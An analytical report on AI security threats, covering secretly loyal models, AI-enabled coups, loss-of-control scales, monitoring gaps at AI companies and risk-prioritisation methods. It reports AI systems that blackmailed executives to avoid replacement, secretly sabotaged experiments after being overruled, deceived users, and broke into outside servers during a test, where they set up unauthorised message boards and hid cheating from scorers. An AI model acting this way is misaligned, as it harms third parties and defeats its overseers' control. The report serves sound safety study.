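The most ambitious form of sabotage would be to make a model secretly work for someone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The model might serve a foreign government or an executive of the company that built it.

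*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one specific flaw into a program whenever it encounters a certain password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help whoever it is loyal to in everything it did, and decide for itself how to help.

Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into models from the open Qwen-2.5 family. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only question the models and read their answers failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking a model directly never exposed its loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took. It is still unknown whether anyone can use current methods to build broad loyalties, which a conspirator would need most.

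Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, an xAI model that in July 2025 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The case is evidence that a released model can favour one person, but poor evidence that anyone has planted a loyalty on purpose.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers whether secret loyalties raise anything new, since researchers have worried about AI systems with hidden goals for a decade. Kwon and colleagues answer that a planted loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives defenders something specific to test for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority suspects, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of rival states, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every insider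 with the necessary access.

A short list of names helps, but false alarms limit how long it can be. If a test for loyalty to one person gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, testing a model with no such loyalty against 25 names would probably produce no false alarms, while testing it against 2,000 would produce about 20.

The same essay gives other reasons for optimism. An attacker's training might misfire, so that a model meant to favour one dictator starts to praise dictators in general, which would expose the tampering, although this has not happened in experiments so far. Models from different companies could also check each other's work, because one conspirator is unlikely to have corrupted them all. That defence fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which is more likely than not according to the essay.

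### From a company to a country

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader of an AI company could use its AI systems to seize control of a state. They note that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, and a leader who expects refusals may never attempt a coup. AI systems that replaced those people might obey the leader's orders.

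Insiders could misuse advanced AI in at least three ways. A government or company might openly build AI systems that put its leader's orders first. A company's leader might build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into other systems.

The second route depends on AI systems doing the company's research. A chief executive could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation would do the same to its successors. No human engineer would have to join the plot, so none could report it. Eventually the army might buy robots or drones that passed every test but still obeyed the executive.

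Almost all of this is conjecture. Davidson and colleagues say that seizing power this way requires AI far more capable than existed in April 2025, and that the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. An attempt would also need several steps to succeed in turn. If there were five, each with an even chance of success given the ones before, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, which is still far too high a chance of losing a democracy. The necessary research systems may not be far off if OpenAI meets its 2028 target.

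A leader who seizes power might also fail to keep it. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone who believed an AI system was loyal might use it to stage a coup, and the system might then take over for its own purposes.

### Who watches the people at the top

Most safeguards against insiders assume that someone senior enforces them. A two-person rule offers little protection against a chief executive if the second person fears for their job. Secrecy can make this worse, because strict compartments that limit what a thief can learn also stop employees from noticing that a senior colleague is misusing a model. An executive could demand sole access to the newest system and give security as the reason, whether or not that was the real motive.

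Davidson and colleagues want security that holds "against senior executives", and Kwon and colleagues want strict controls on who can alter the training process, with no exemption for executives. In practice, a change to a frontier model's training might need approval from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, and records of who used the most capable models might go to an outside auditor as they are made. A conspirator who used AI systems as researchers to plant a secret loyalty in a model would have to tell them what to do, probably in plain language. Those instructions would be the best evidence of the plot, and an executive could delete them if the company held the only copy.

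One objection to adding overseers is that each one becomes another insider. An auditor who can read the training records can also sell them. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to advanced AI with several independent groups, which would give thieves more places to steal it from. A government inspector might serve a president who wants the technology for partisan purposes. Boards also have limits. OpenAI's staff took their warnings to the board, and some still thought that little had changed.

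Dividing the job reduces these problems. An auditor could see the records but not the weights, a regulator could see the auditor's findings, and employees could report to either without going through management. A plot would then need help from several organisations with different interests. This would slow emergency responses somewhat and would not stop a leader who was willing to break the law openly. But it would make a secret attempt much riskier, and Davidson and colleagues think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

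They also recommend training AI research systems to refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. These refusals could replace some of the protection lost when there are fewer human employees to refuse. But a developer can rely on them only if it can make its AI systems behave as intended when nobody is checking.

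## AI systems that act against their developers

An AI system can harm its developer or strangers even when nobody wants it to. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including shortcuts nobody foresaw. Researchers call such shortcuts *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a game-playing system that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

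An AI that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game, instead of finishing the race, does no damage. But a model that cheats in the same way may now also have passwords, plenty of computing power and the skill to find flaws in software. If it can't complete a task honestly, it may try to break into someone's server. It can do this without any hostility or planted loyalty to someone else.

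A model that learns to cheat on tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, in November 2025 Anthropic described an experimental model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

### Degrees of loss of control

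People use "loss of control" for anything from a brief malfunction to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort such events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to stop). The team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It distinguishes three degrees:

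- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the level at which the US government counts an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The scale's boundaries are rough. The team placed 12 scenarios from the literature on it, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The team left out human disempowerment because it considered it too uncertain, so the scale has no clear place for a future in which people survive but can never again direct their AI systems.

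The scale is still useful, because official definitions disagree about where loss of control begins. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. The degrees also do not measure motive. Stix and colleagues expect that "pure malfunctions" could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved misalignment.

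### The case for calling a model an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that AI models already meet the US government's definition of an insider threat. The definition covers anyone who uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it doesn't matter whether a model is capable of malice. Models now run on the American military's classified networks, and in experiments models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves.

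Most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover software. The memo recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and limiting what they can do if testing and monitoring both fail.

The argument from the definition is sound, but it doesn't support the memo's further claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The same definition covers both a spy and a clerk who loses a laptop, and they require different precautions. The right precautions for AI systems depend on what the systems do.

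### Experiments in invented companies

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to have the model replaced and was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with its assigned goal.

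When both conditions were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was zero, but rose to 12 per cent after a small addition to the prompt. Either condition alone could also trigger harmful behaviour, but the researchers saw none when both were absent.

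The researchers measured these rates in scenarios where they had deliberately removed the harmless options. Models generally preferred such options when they were available. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use at the time. The rates are therefore a poor forecast of how often an office assistant would blackmail its manager, but they show that safety training had not ruled out blackmail.

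These models are now old, and Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer ones. It attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

Newer models have shown other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) assigned 12 newer models to run an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, after each model had objected to the experiment and been overruled. Each model had 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of them, and in 11 it did so secretly while presenting the work as normal. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But all 12 models stopped or changed the experiment without permission at least twice and told the team about it.

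Twenty runs are too few to show that a model does not sabotage its work. A model that sabotaged one run in ten would have about a 12 per cent chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. The researchers advise against ranking the models by these results.

By then there was also a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

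### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how each company used and monitored its models. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

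It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
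- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

Some of the evidence on motive comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. Twenty-five involved both deception and actions beyond the agent's permitted scope. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents erased the evidence effectively, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

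Like the public incident databases, the collection can't show how often such incidents happen. METR picked its 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. Companies may also have missed worse incidents or not disclosed them.

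The exercise also depended on the companies' cooperation. They could redact private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to its conclusions. If these arrangements biased the report, they probably made the companies look better than they should.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

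In July 2026, two months after METR published its report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had reduced their safeguards to measure everything they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

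OpenAI reports that the AI systems ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrative access to a research cluster. They also got into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that they accessed four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

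There were warnings for almost two months before the Hugging Face breach. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with accounts from Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for help |
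| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
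| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, and announces this the next day |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover that its own agents were inside another company's systems. The people who handled the 5 July incident did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

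METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer would check their answers. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the study found that the agents had worked out how to produce answers before they attacked. They spent most of their effort making those answers look honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were preparing for, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

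About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some of the others declined. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires closer monitoring of its most capable models. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

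Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, count the break-in among the first real cases of bounded loss of control. That classification seems too severe, because the harm made public so far falls well short of the "great damage or suffering" in Apollo's own definition. On the 2025 scale, the break-in looks more like a deviation that came close to being something worse, since the agents had the skill to do far more damage and OpenAI wasn't watching.

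### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

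Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that judgement and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but it mostly carried on when the researchers re-ran the episode.

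Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI hacked another. They also cite reports that OpenAI's agents interfered with American and Australian government websites.

### Thirty thousand agents

The *Handoff* report also shows how much work AI systems now do inside the companies that build them. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, while people supervised and approved the results.

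Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human reviewers see less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity at either company. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform.

Even a quick response leaves agents time to act. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. A company would surely read faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

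### How human and AI insiders differ

A new model has no track record to check, but its developer can expose it to the same temptation thousands of times, which an employer can't do with a person. But the model may recognise the test. In one experiment in the 2025 study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic's testing before release also failed to predict the company's four incidents, because nobody had thought to test a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real.

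Harmful acts that are too rare to show up in testing can become frequent when a developer runs many copies of a model. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 30,000 copies then each complete one task a day, the developer should expect three harmful acts a day. In a human organisation with 5 malicious people among 5,000, the other 4,995 may notice something. By contrast, copies of one model share their training and may share its faults, so having one check another is a weak version of the two-person rule. But copies don't all act alike; some agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face.

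A model doesn't show the usual warning signs of a human insider, such as gambling debts or unaffordable purchases. It does leave a written record of its reasoning, which employers don't get from staff, but that record may be incomplete or misleading.

Threatening a model with punishment could make matters worse. In the 2025 tests, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when nothing else conflicted with their goals. Developers can instead retrain a model, which is closer to repair than to punishment. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but even the lower rate would be unacceptable in a human employee.

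Developers have their greatest advantage after something has gone wrong, because they can rerun the incident. Investigators could not do this for the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which Bruce Ivins was the suspect, or for the draining of oil at the Doel nuclear plant. Anthropic could restart a model from a chosen moment, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acted differently. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had attacked a company that it correctly recognised as real, because it assumed the exercise allowed this. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

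### Whether these are accidents

Many of the people closest to the incidents don't regard the AI as an adversary. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the security executive Kok Tin Gan says that nobody should be surprised when an AI system with a goal and the freedom to act achieves that goal in ways its owner did not intend. Gan recommends governing what authority the system has and which actions need approval.

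If loss of control is a kind of accident, safety methods from aviation and chemical engineering may suit it better than planning against an enemy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three such methods to an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. The methods are based on the assumption that disasters can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of them, the analyst treats the company as a set of controllers, such as managers, reviewers and monitoring software, and considers what would happen if each acted too late, failed to act, or acted on poor information.

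The team found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in what companies publish about their controls. For instance, the documents identify someone who can expand a model's use, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict the model. Such people may exist without being named publicly. The team did not try to estimate the probability of loss of control, because there is no agreed way to break it into measurable steps and no past catastrophe to learn from.

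Much of the July incident fits this approach well, and an investigation that looked only for a culprit would have missed it. One team saw a warning in May, on-call staff received an alert in June and let the test continue, and another team handled an outage in July without understanding it. OpenAI's later reforms include clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address a problem close to the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public record.

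After OpenAI's repairs cut off the agents' message board and internet access, the agents found new ways to restore both. They also tried to hide activity they thought the scorer would count as cheating. Cox's objection to fixed probabilities, that attackers adapt to defences, therefore applies to these agents, even though they had no ill will toward Hugging Face.

A developer should design its barriers as if against an adversary, because the AI system inside them may search for weaknesses. It should also use hazard analysis on the organisation around those barriers. Whether a case is called an "accident" or an "insider threat" matters more for blame. "Accident" is more comfortable for a company, and Anthropic used a similar label for a month before investigating further. "Insider threat" has a different drawback, which is that security teams tend to keep such cases secret when other developers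 need to hear about them. Anthropic, for example, began its search only after OpenAI had spoken publicly.

### When the motive is a test score

Singer's formula calculates threat by multiplying capability by intent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly capable, but they targeted the company because they expected to find something useful there, not because they wanted to hurt it. An analyst who took intent to mean hostility would have scored the threat at zero, even on the day of the break-in.

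The agents did not intend to cause harm, but they plainly intended the harmful actions they took, and several wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. They formed that intention partway through the task, so no assessment beforehand could have found it in the model the way an intelligence service might discover a rival's plan.

A developer can instead assess the incentive by asking which tasks a system could finish more easily if it broke the rules. This would have worked well in July. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up about 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by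 a factor of more than 100. A rating for "intent" therefore reflects the setting as well as the model.

The right remedy still depends on why a model misbehaves. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely, which should help if a model misbehaves to get a higher score. This training would do little about a model that pursued power for its own sake, because such a model would have good reason to behave well in tests and wait. METR had found no such model in real use by the spring, but it would also have found none if a model were hiding its aims successfully.

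The two motives may also be harder to tell apart than they sound. The July incident started with an exam, but some agents then stopped working on their own tasks and gathered a kind of power by collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

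## Choosing which threats to design for

A developer can't afford to defend fully against every threat. It has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on stopping foreign spies, dishonest staff, its own AI systems or fraudsters who use its chatbot. A defence is worth only as much as the harm it prevents, so the largest threat may not be the best place to spend the money.

### Two packages at the same price

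Suppose a developer uses the risk formula (chance of attempt × chance of success × damage) to estimate the yearly loss from each threat. The formula shows which guesses the decision depends on, but it can't predict how attackers will adapt. The numbers here are invented. Damage is measured in points because some of it falls on people outside the company and is hard to price.

The developer can afford one of two packages. The first, isolation, cuts the developer's network off from the outside world and limits how fast data can leave. This reduces an outsider's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.05 and an AI system's from 0.1 to 0.05. The second vets staff and requires two people to approve sensitive actions. This reduces an insider's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, and an outsider's from 0.2 to 0.15 because some outsiders need help from staff.

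| Threat | Chance of attempt | Chance of success | Damage | Yearly loss | Loss with isolation | Loss with vetting and dual approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Insider | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| AI system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 150 | 13.5 | 6.75 | 13.5 |
| Public misuse | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | | | 36 | 21.75 | 27.1 |

Isolation saves 14.25 points a year and vetting with dual approval saves 8.9, so isolation is the better choice. More than half of its saving comes from protection against outsiders, even though the AI system is the larger threat.

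The result depends heavily on the chance of an insider attempt, which is probably the developer's least reliable estimate. Each 0.1 increase in that chance adds 3.2 points to what vetting saves and nothing to what isolation saves. Vetting saves more than isolation once the chance passes about 0.37. The public record of insider cases at AI companies is far too limited to distinguish a chance of 0.2 from one of 0.37.

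Isolation could also make an insider attempt more likely, because outsiders who can no longer break in may start recruiting staff. If this doubles the chance of an attempt to 0.4, the loss from insiders rises from 8 to 16, and isolation saves only 6.25 points, less than vetting. Even if every outsider gave up on direct attacks, which would remove the remaining 2.5 points of loss from them, isolation would save 8.75 points, still slightly less than vetting.

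The savings from the two packages can't be added together either. If vetting does nothing more against outsiders once isolation is in place, adding vetting saves 6.4 points instead of 8.9. But it saves 12.8 if isolation has also doubled the chance of an insider attempt. A developer that isolates its network first should therefore have vetting ready before outsiders start targeting its staff.

Neither package addresses public misuse. If better checks on customer accounts halved the chance that misuse succeeds, they would save 2.25 points. This saving is small, but the checks would be better value than isolation if they cost less than about a sixth as much. A developer that counted only its own losses might never consider them, because most of the damage falls on the public.

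### When threats combine

The table treats each threat as separate, but an outsider who recruits an insider belongs in two rows. Suppose insiders help with a fifth of outsider attempts, raising the chance that those attempts succeed from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss from those attempts then rises from 2 points to 8, and the table's total rises from 36 to 42.

An outsider can also become an insider. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs at American companies. Some used "laptop farms" to reach their employers' systems. Isolation would do little to stop someone the company has hired and given a password, unless it also ended remote work.

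An insider with an AI agent is more dangerous than either alone. Gekker and colleagues point out that an agent can run thousands of probes at once without tiring, but needs a human accomplice to plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. The insider may also be able to blame the agent for actions they secretly requested.

Outsiders can use a company's agents too, by hiding instructions in material that the agents read. An ordinary intruder has to keep sending commands into the network, which defenders can detect. An agent already inside the network, with wide permissions, may be able to choose its next steps without further contact from the attacker. If it works with other agents, it may pass the attacker's instructions to them.

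When one company loses control of its AI, the result can be an outside attack on another company, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. To prepare for this, Hugging Face only needed to include very capable software among the outside attackers in its threat model. It didn't need a theory of misalignment. OpenAI needed to include damage to other companies among the harms its own AI could cause. Every developer should now assume that some of its outside attackers will be other companies' AI agents.

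These combinations make it more useful to protect the steps that several attacks share. A foreign spy, a bribed engineer and a misaligned model all have to get the weights out of the building, so a limit on outgoing data hinders all three, whether they act alone or together.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

A developer may have some basis for estimating how often criminals will probe its network, but it has almost none for estimating how often a model more capable than any before it will try to escape. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses such cases, in which people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. This kind of uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

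Writing down a precise number without the evidence to support it gives a false impression of knowledge. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this "incredible certitude" and blames it partly on incentives, since the public and the scientific community both reward definite answers. A security chief asking a board for money faces similar pressure. It is more honest to give a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

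Suppose the developer in the example knows only that the chance of an insider attempt is between 0 and 0.6, and that isolation wouldn't change it. If the top of the range were 0.3 instead, the developer could choose isolation without knowing more, because vetting is the better choice only above 0.37. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis for regulators. For example, a rule that costs $100 million is worth adopting if its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, even if nobody can say where in that range they fall.

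Here the break-even point falls inside the range, so the developer needs another way to choose. It could treat every value as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.3 and favours isolation. Sunstein considers that assumption arbitrary, because knowing nothing about the values is no reason to think them equally likely.

The next table gives the total yearly loss at each end of the range. Regret is the loss with the chosen package minus the loss with whichever package would have been better.

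| Package | Loss if the chance is 0 | Loss if the chance is 0.6 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 13.75 | 37.75 | 37.75 | 7.45 |
| Vetting and dual approval | 25.5 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 11.75 |

**Worst-case planning**, or *maximin*, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is vetting, because 30.3 is less than 37.75. Lawfare defends this approach for regulating AI when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Sunstein illustrates its appeal with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. It is sensible to take the second if you know nothing about the odds.

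That choice is easy because the extra $50 matters so little. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense mainly when probabilities are unknown, the possible gains matter little and the worst outcomes are intolerable. Outside such cases, it can be very expensive. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A worst-case planner would ban it, although a loss of $10 million may not matter much to a country.

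The rule is also hard for an AI developer to apply because several threats could end in catastrophe. A stolen model might help start a war, and a misaligned one might escape permanently. The developer can't use worst-case planning to decide which to prevent first without knowing which catastrophe is worse.

It also directs money towards defending against the strongest attacker, whom the developer may be unable to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls security against superpowers implausible and recommends designing for well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders instead. Gekker and colleagues are more hopeful about defending against superpowers, but they estimate that a company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, whereas SL5 would take at least five years and need the government's help. A developer that worked only on SL5 could spend those years exposed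 to criminals whom it could have stopped much sooner.

**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Manski (2019) calls this choice "uniformly nearest to optimal" in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. In the example it favours isolation, which falls short of the best choice by at most 7.45 points, compared with 11.75 for vetting. Unlike worst-case planning, this rule accounts for what the developer gives up by being cautious.

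The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that theorists have recognised this weakness since the statistician Leonard Savage wrote about the rule in 1951. Suppose someone proposes barring all staff from the weights, which would disrupt work so badly that the total loss would be 25.8 however likely an insider attempt was. This plan's largest regret is 12.05, so the rule would not select it. But it would do better than isolation if the chance of an insider attempt were 0.6, which raises isolation's largest regret to 11.95. Vetting's largest regret is still 11.75, so the rule now selects vetting instead of isolation, and a manager who wanted that result could get it by proposing a ban that nobody would adopt.

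The developer can also rely less on any of the guesses by looking for measures that help against several threats, such as the limit on outgoing data. Such measures work well when attackers switch methods, because an outsider who gives up on hacking and bribes an engineer still has to get past the limit.

However, a measure that helps against many threats may help only a little against each. One that cut the chance of success by a fifth for outsiders, insiders and AI systems would save 6.3 points in the original example, less than either package. With only one shared barrier, a single flaw can let every kind of attacker through. Looking for measures that cover several threats can also leave out threats that need their own remedy, such as fraud with a public chatbot.

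None of these rules is right for every decision. Manski writes that there is no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain after discarding any that another option equals or beats in every case. It seems sensible to discard those first and then check the break-even point. If the decision is still open, worst-case planning suits irreversible outcomes, provided the precaution is fairly cheap and likely to work. Minimax regret suits more ordinary losses, as long as the developer decides which options are serious before calculating the regrets.

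Another option is to wait for better evidence, though Sunstein warns that delay has downsides that are hard to estimate for the same reason the decision is hard. Delaying a decision about monitoring software is less risky than delaying one about a building.

### What the experts ranked first

Asking experts is another way to set priorities without reliable probabilities. Gekker and colleagues did this for the whole field of AI security. They interviewed five of the 30 senior specialists they had invited and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added projects and rated each one's importance. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing work on it.

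Participants rated importance from 1 to 5. The team converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, then took the average. It calculated cost-effectiveness as

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The table shows some of the scores for the final list of 68 projects.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
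|---|---|---|
| American strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats, shared with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may do outside their own systems | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Government-backed checks on sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |
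| Specifications for the most demanding tests by mock attackers | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub of security tools and guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Deterrence, which would include commitments to respond to the theft of model weights with measures such as sanctions, ranked first for importance. Its lead over intelligence sharing is only 0.14 points, far too small to be meaningful. A rating of 5 counts for 100 and a rating of 4 for only 10, so if one participant changed a 5 for deterrence to a 4, its average would fall by at least 6.4 points and it would rank fifth or lower. The participants also disagreed about deterrence more than about most projects, and were much closer to agreement on intelligence sharing and confidential computing.

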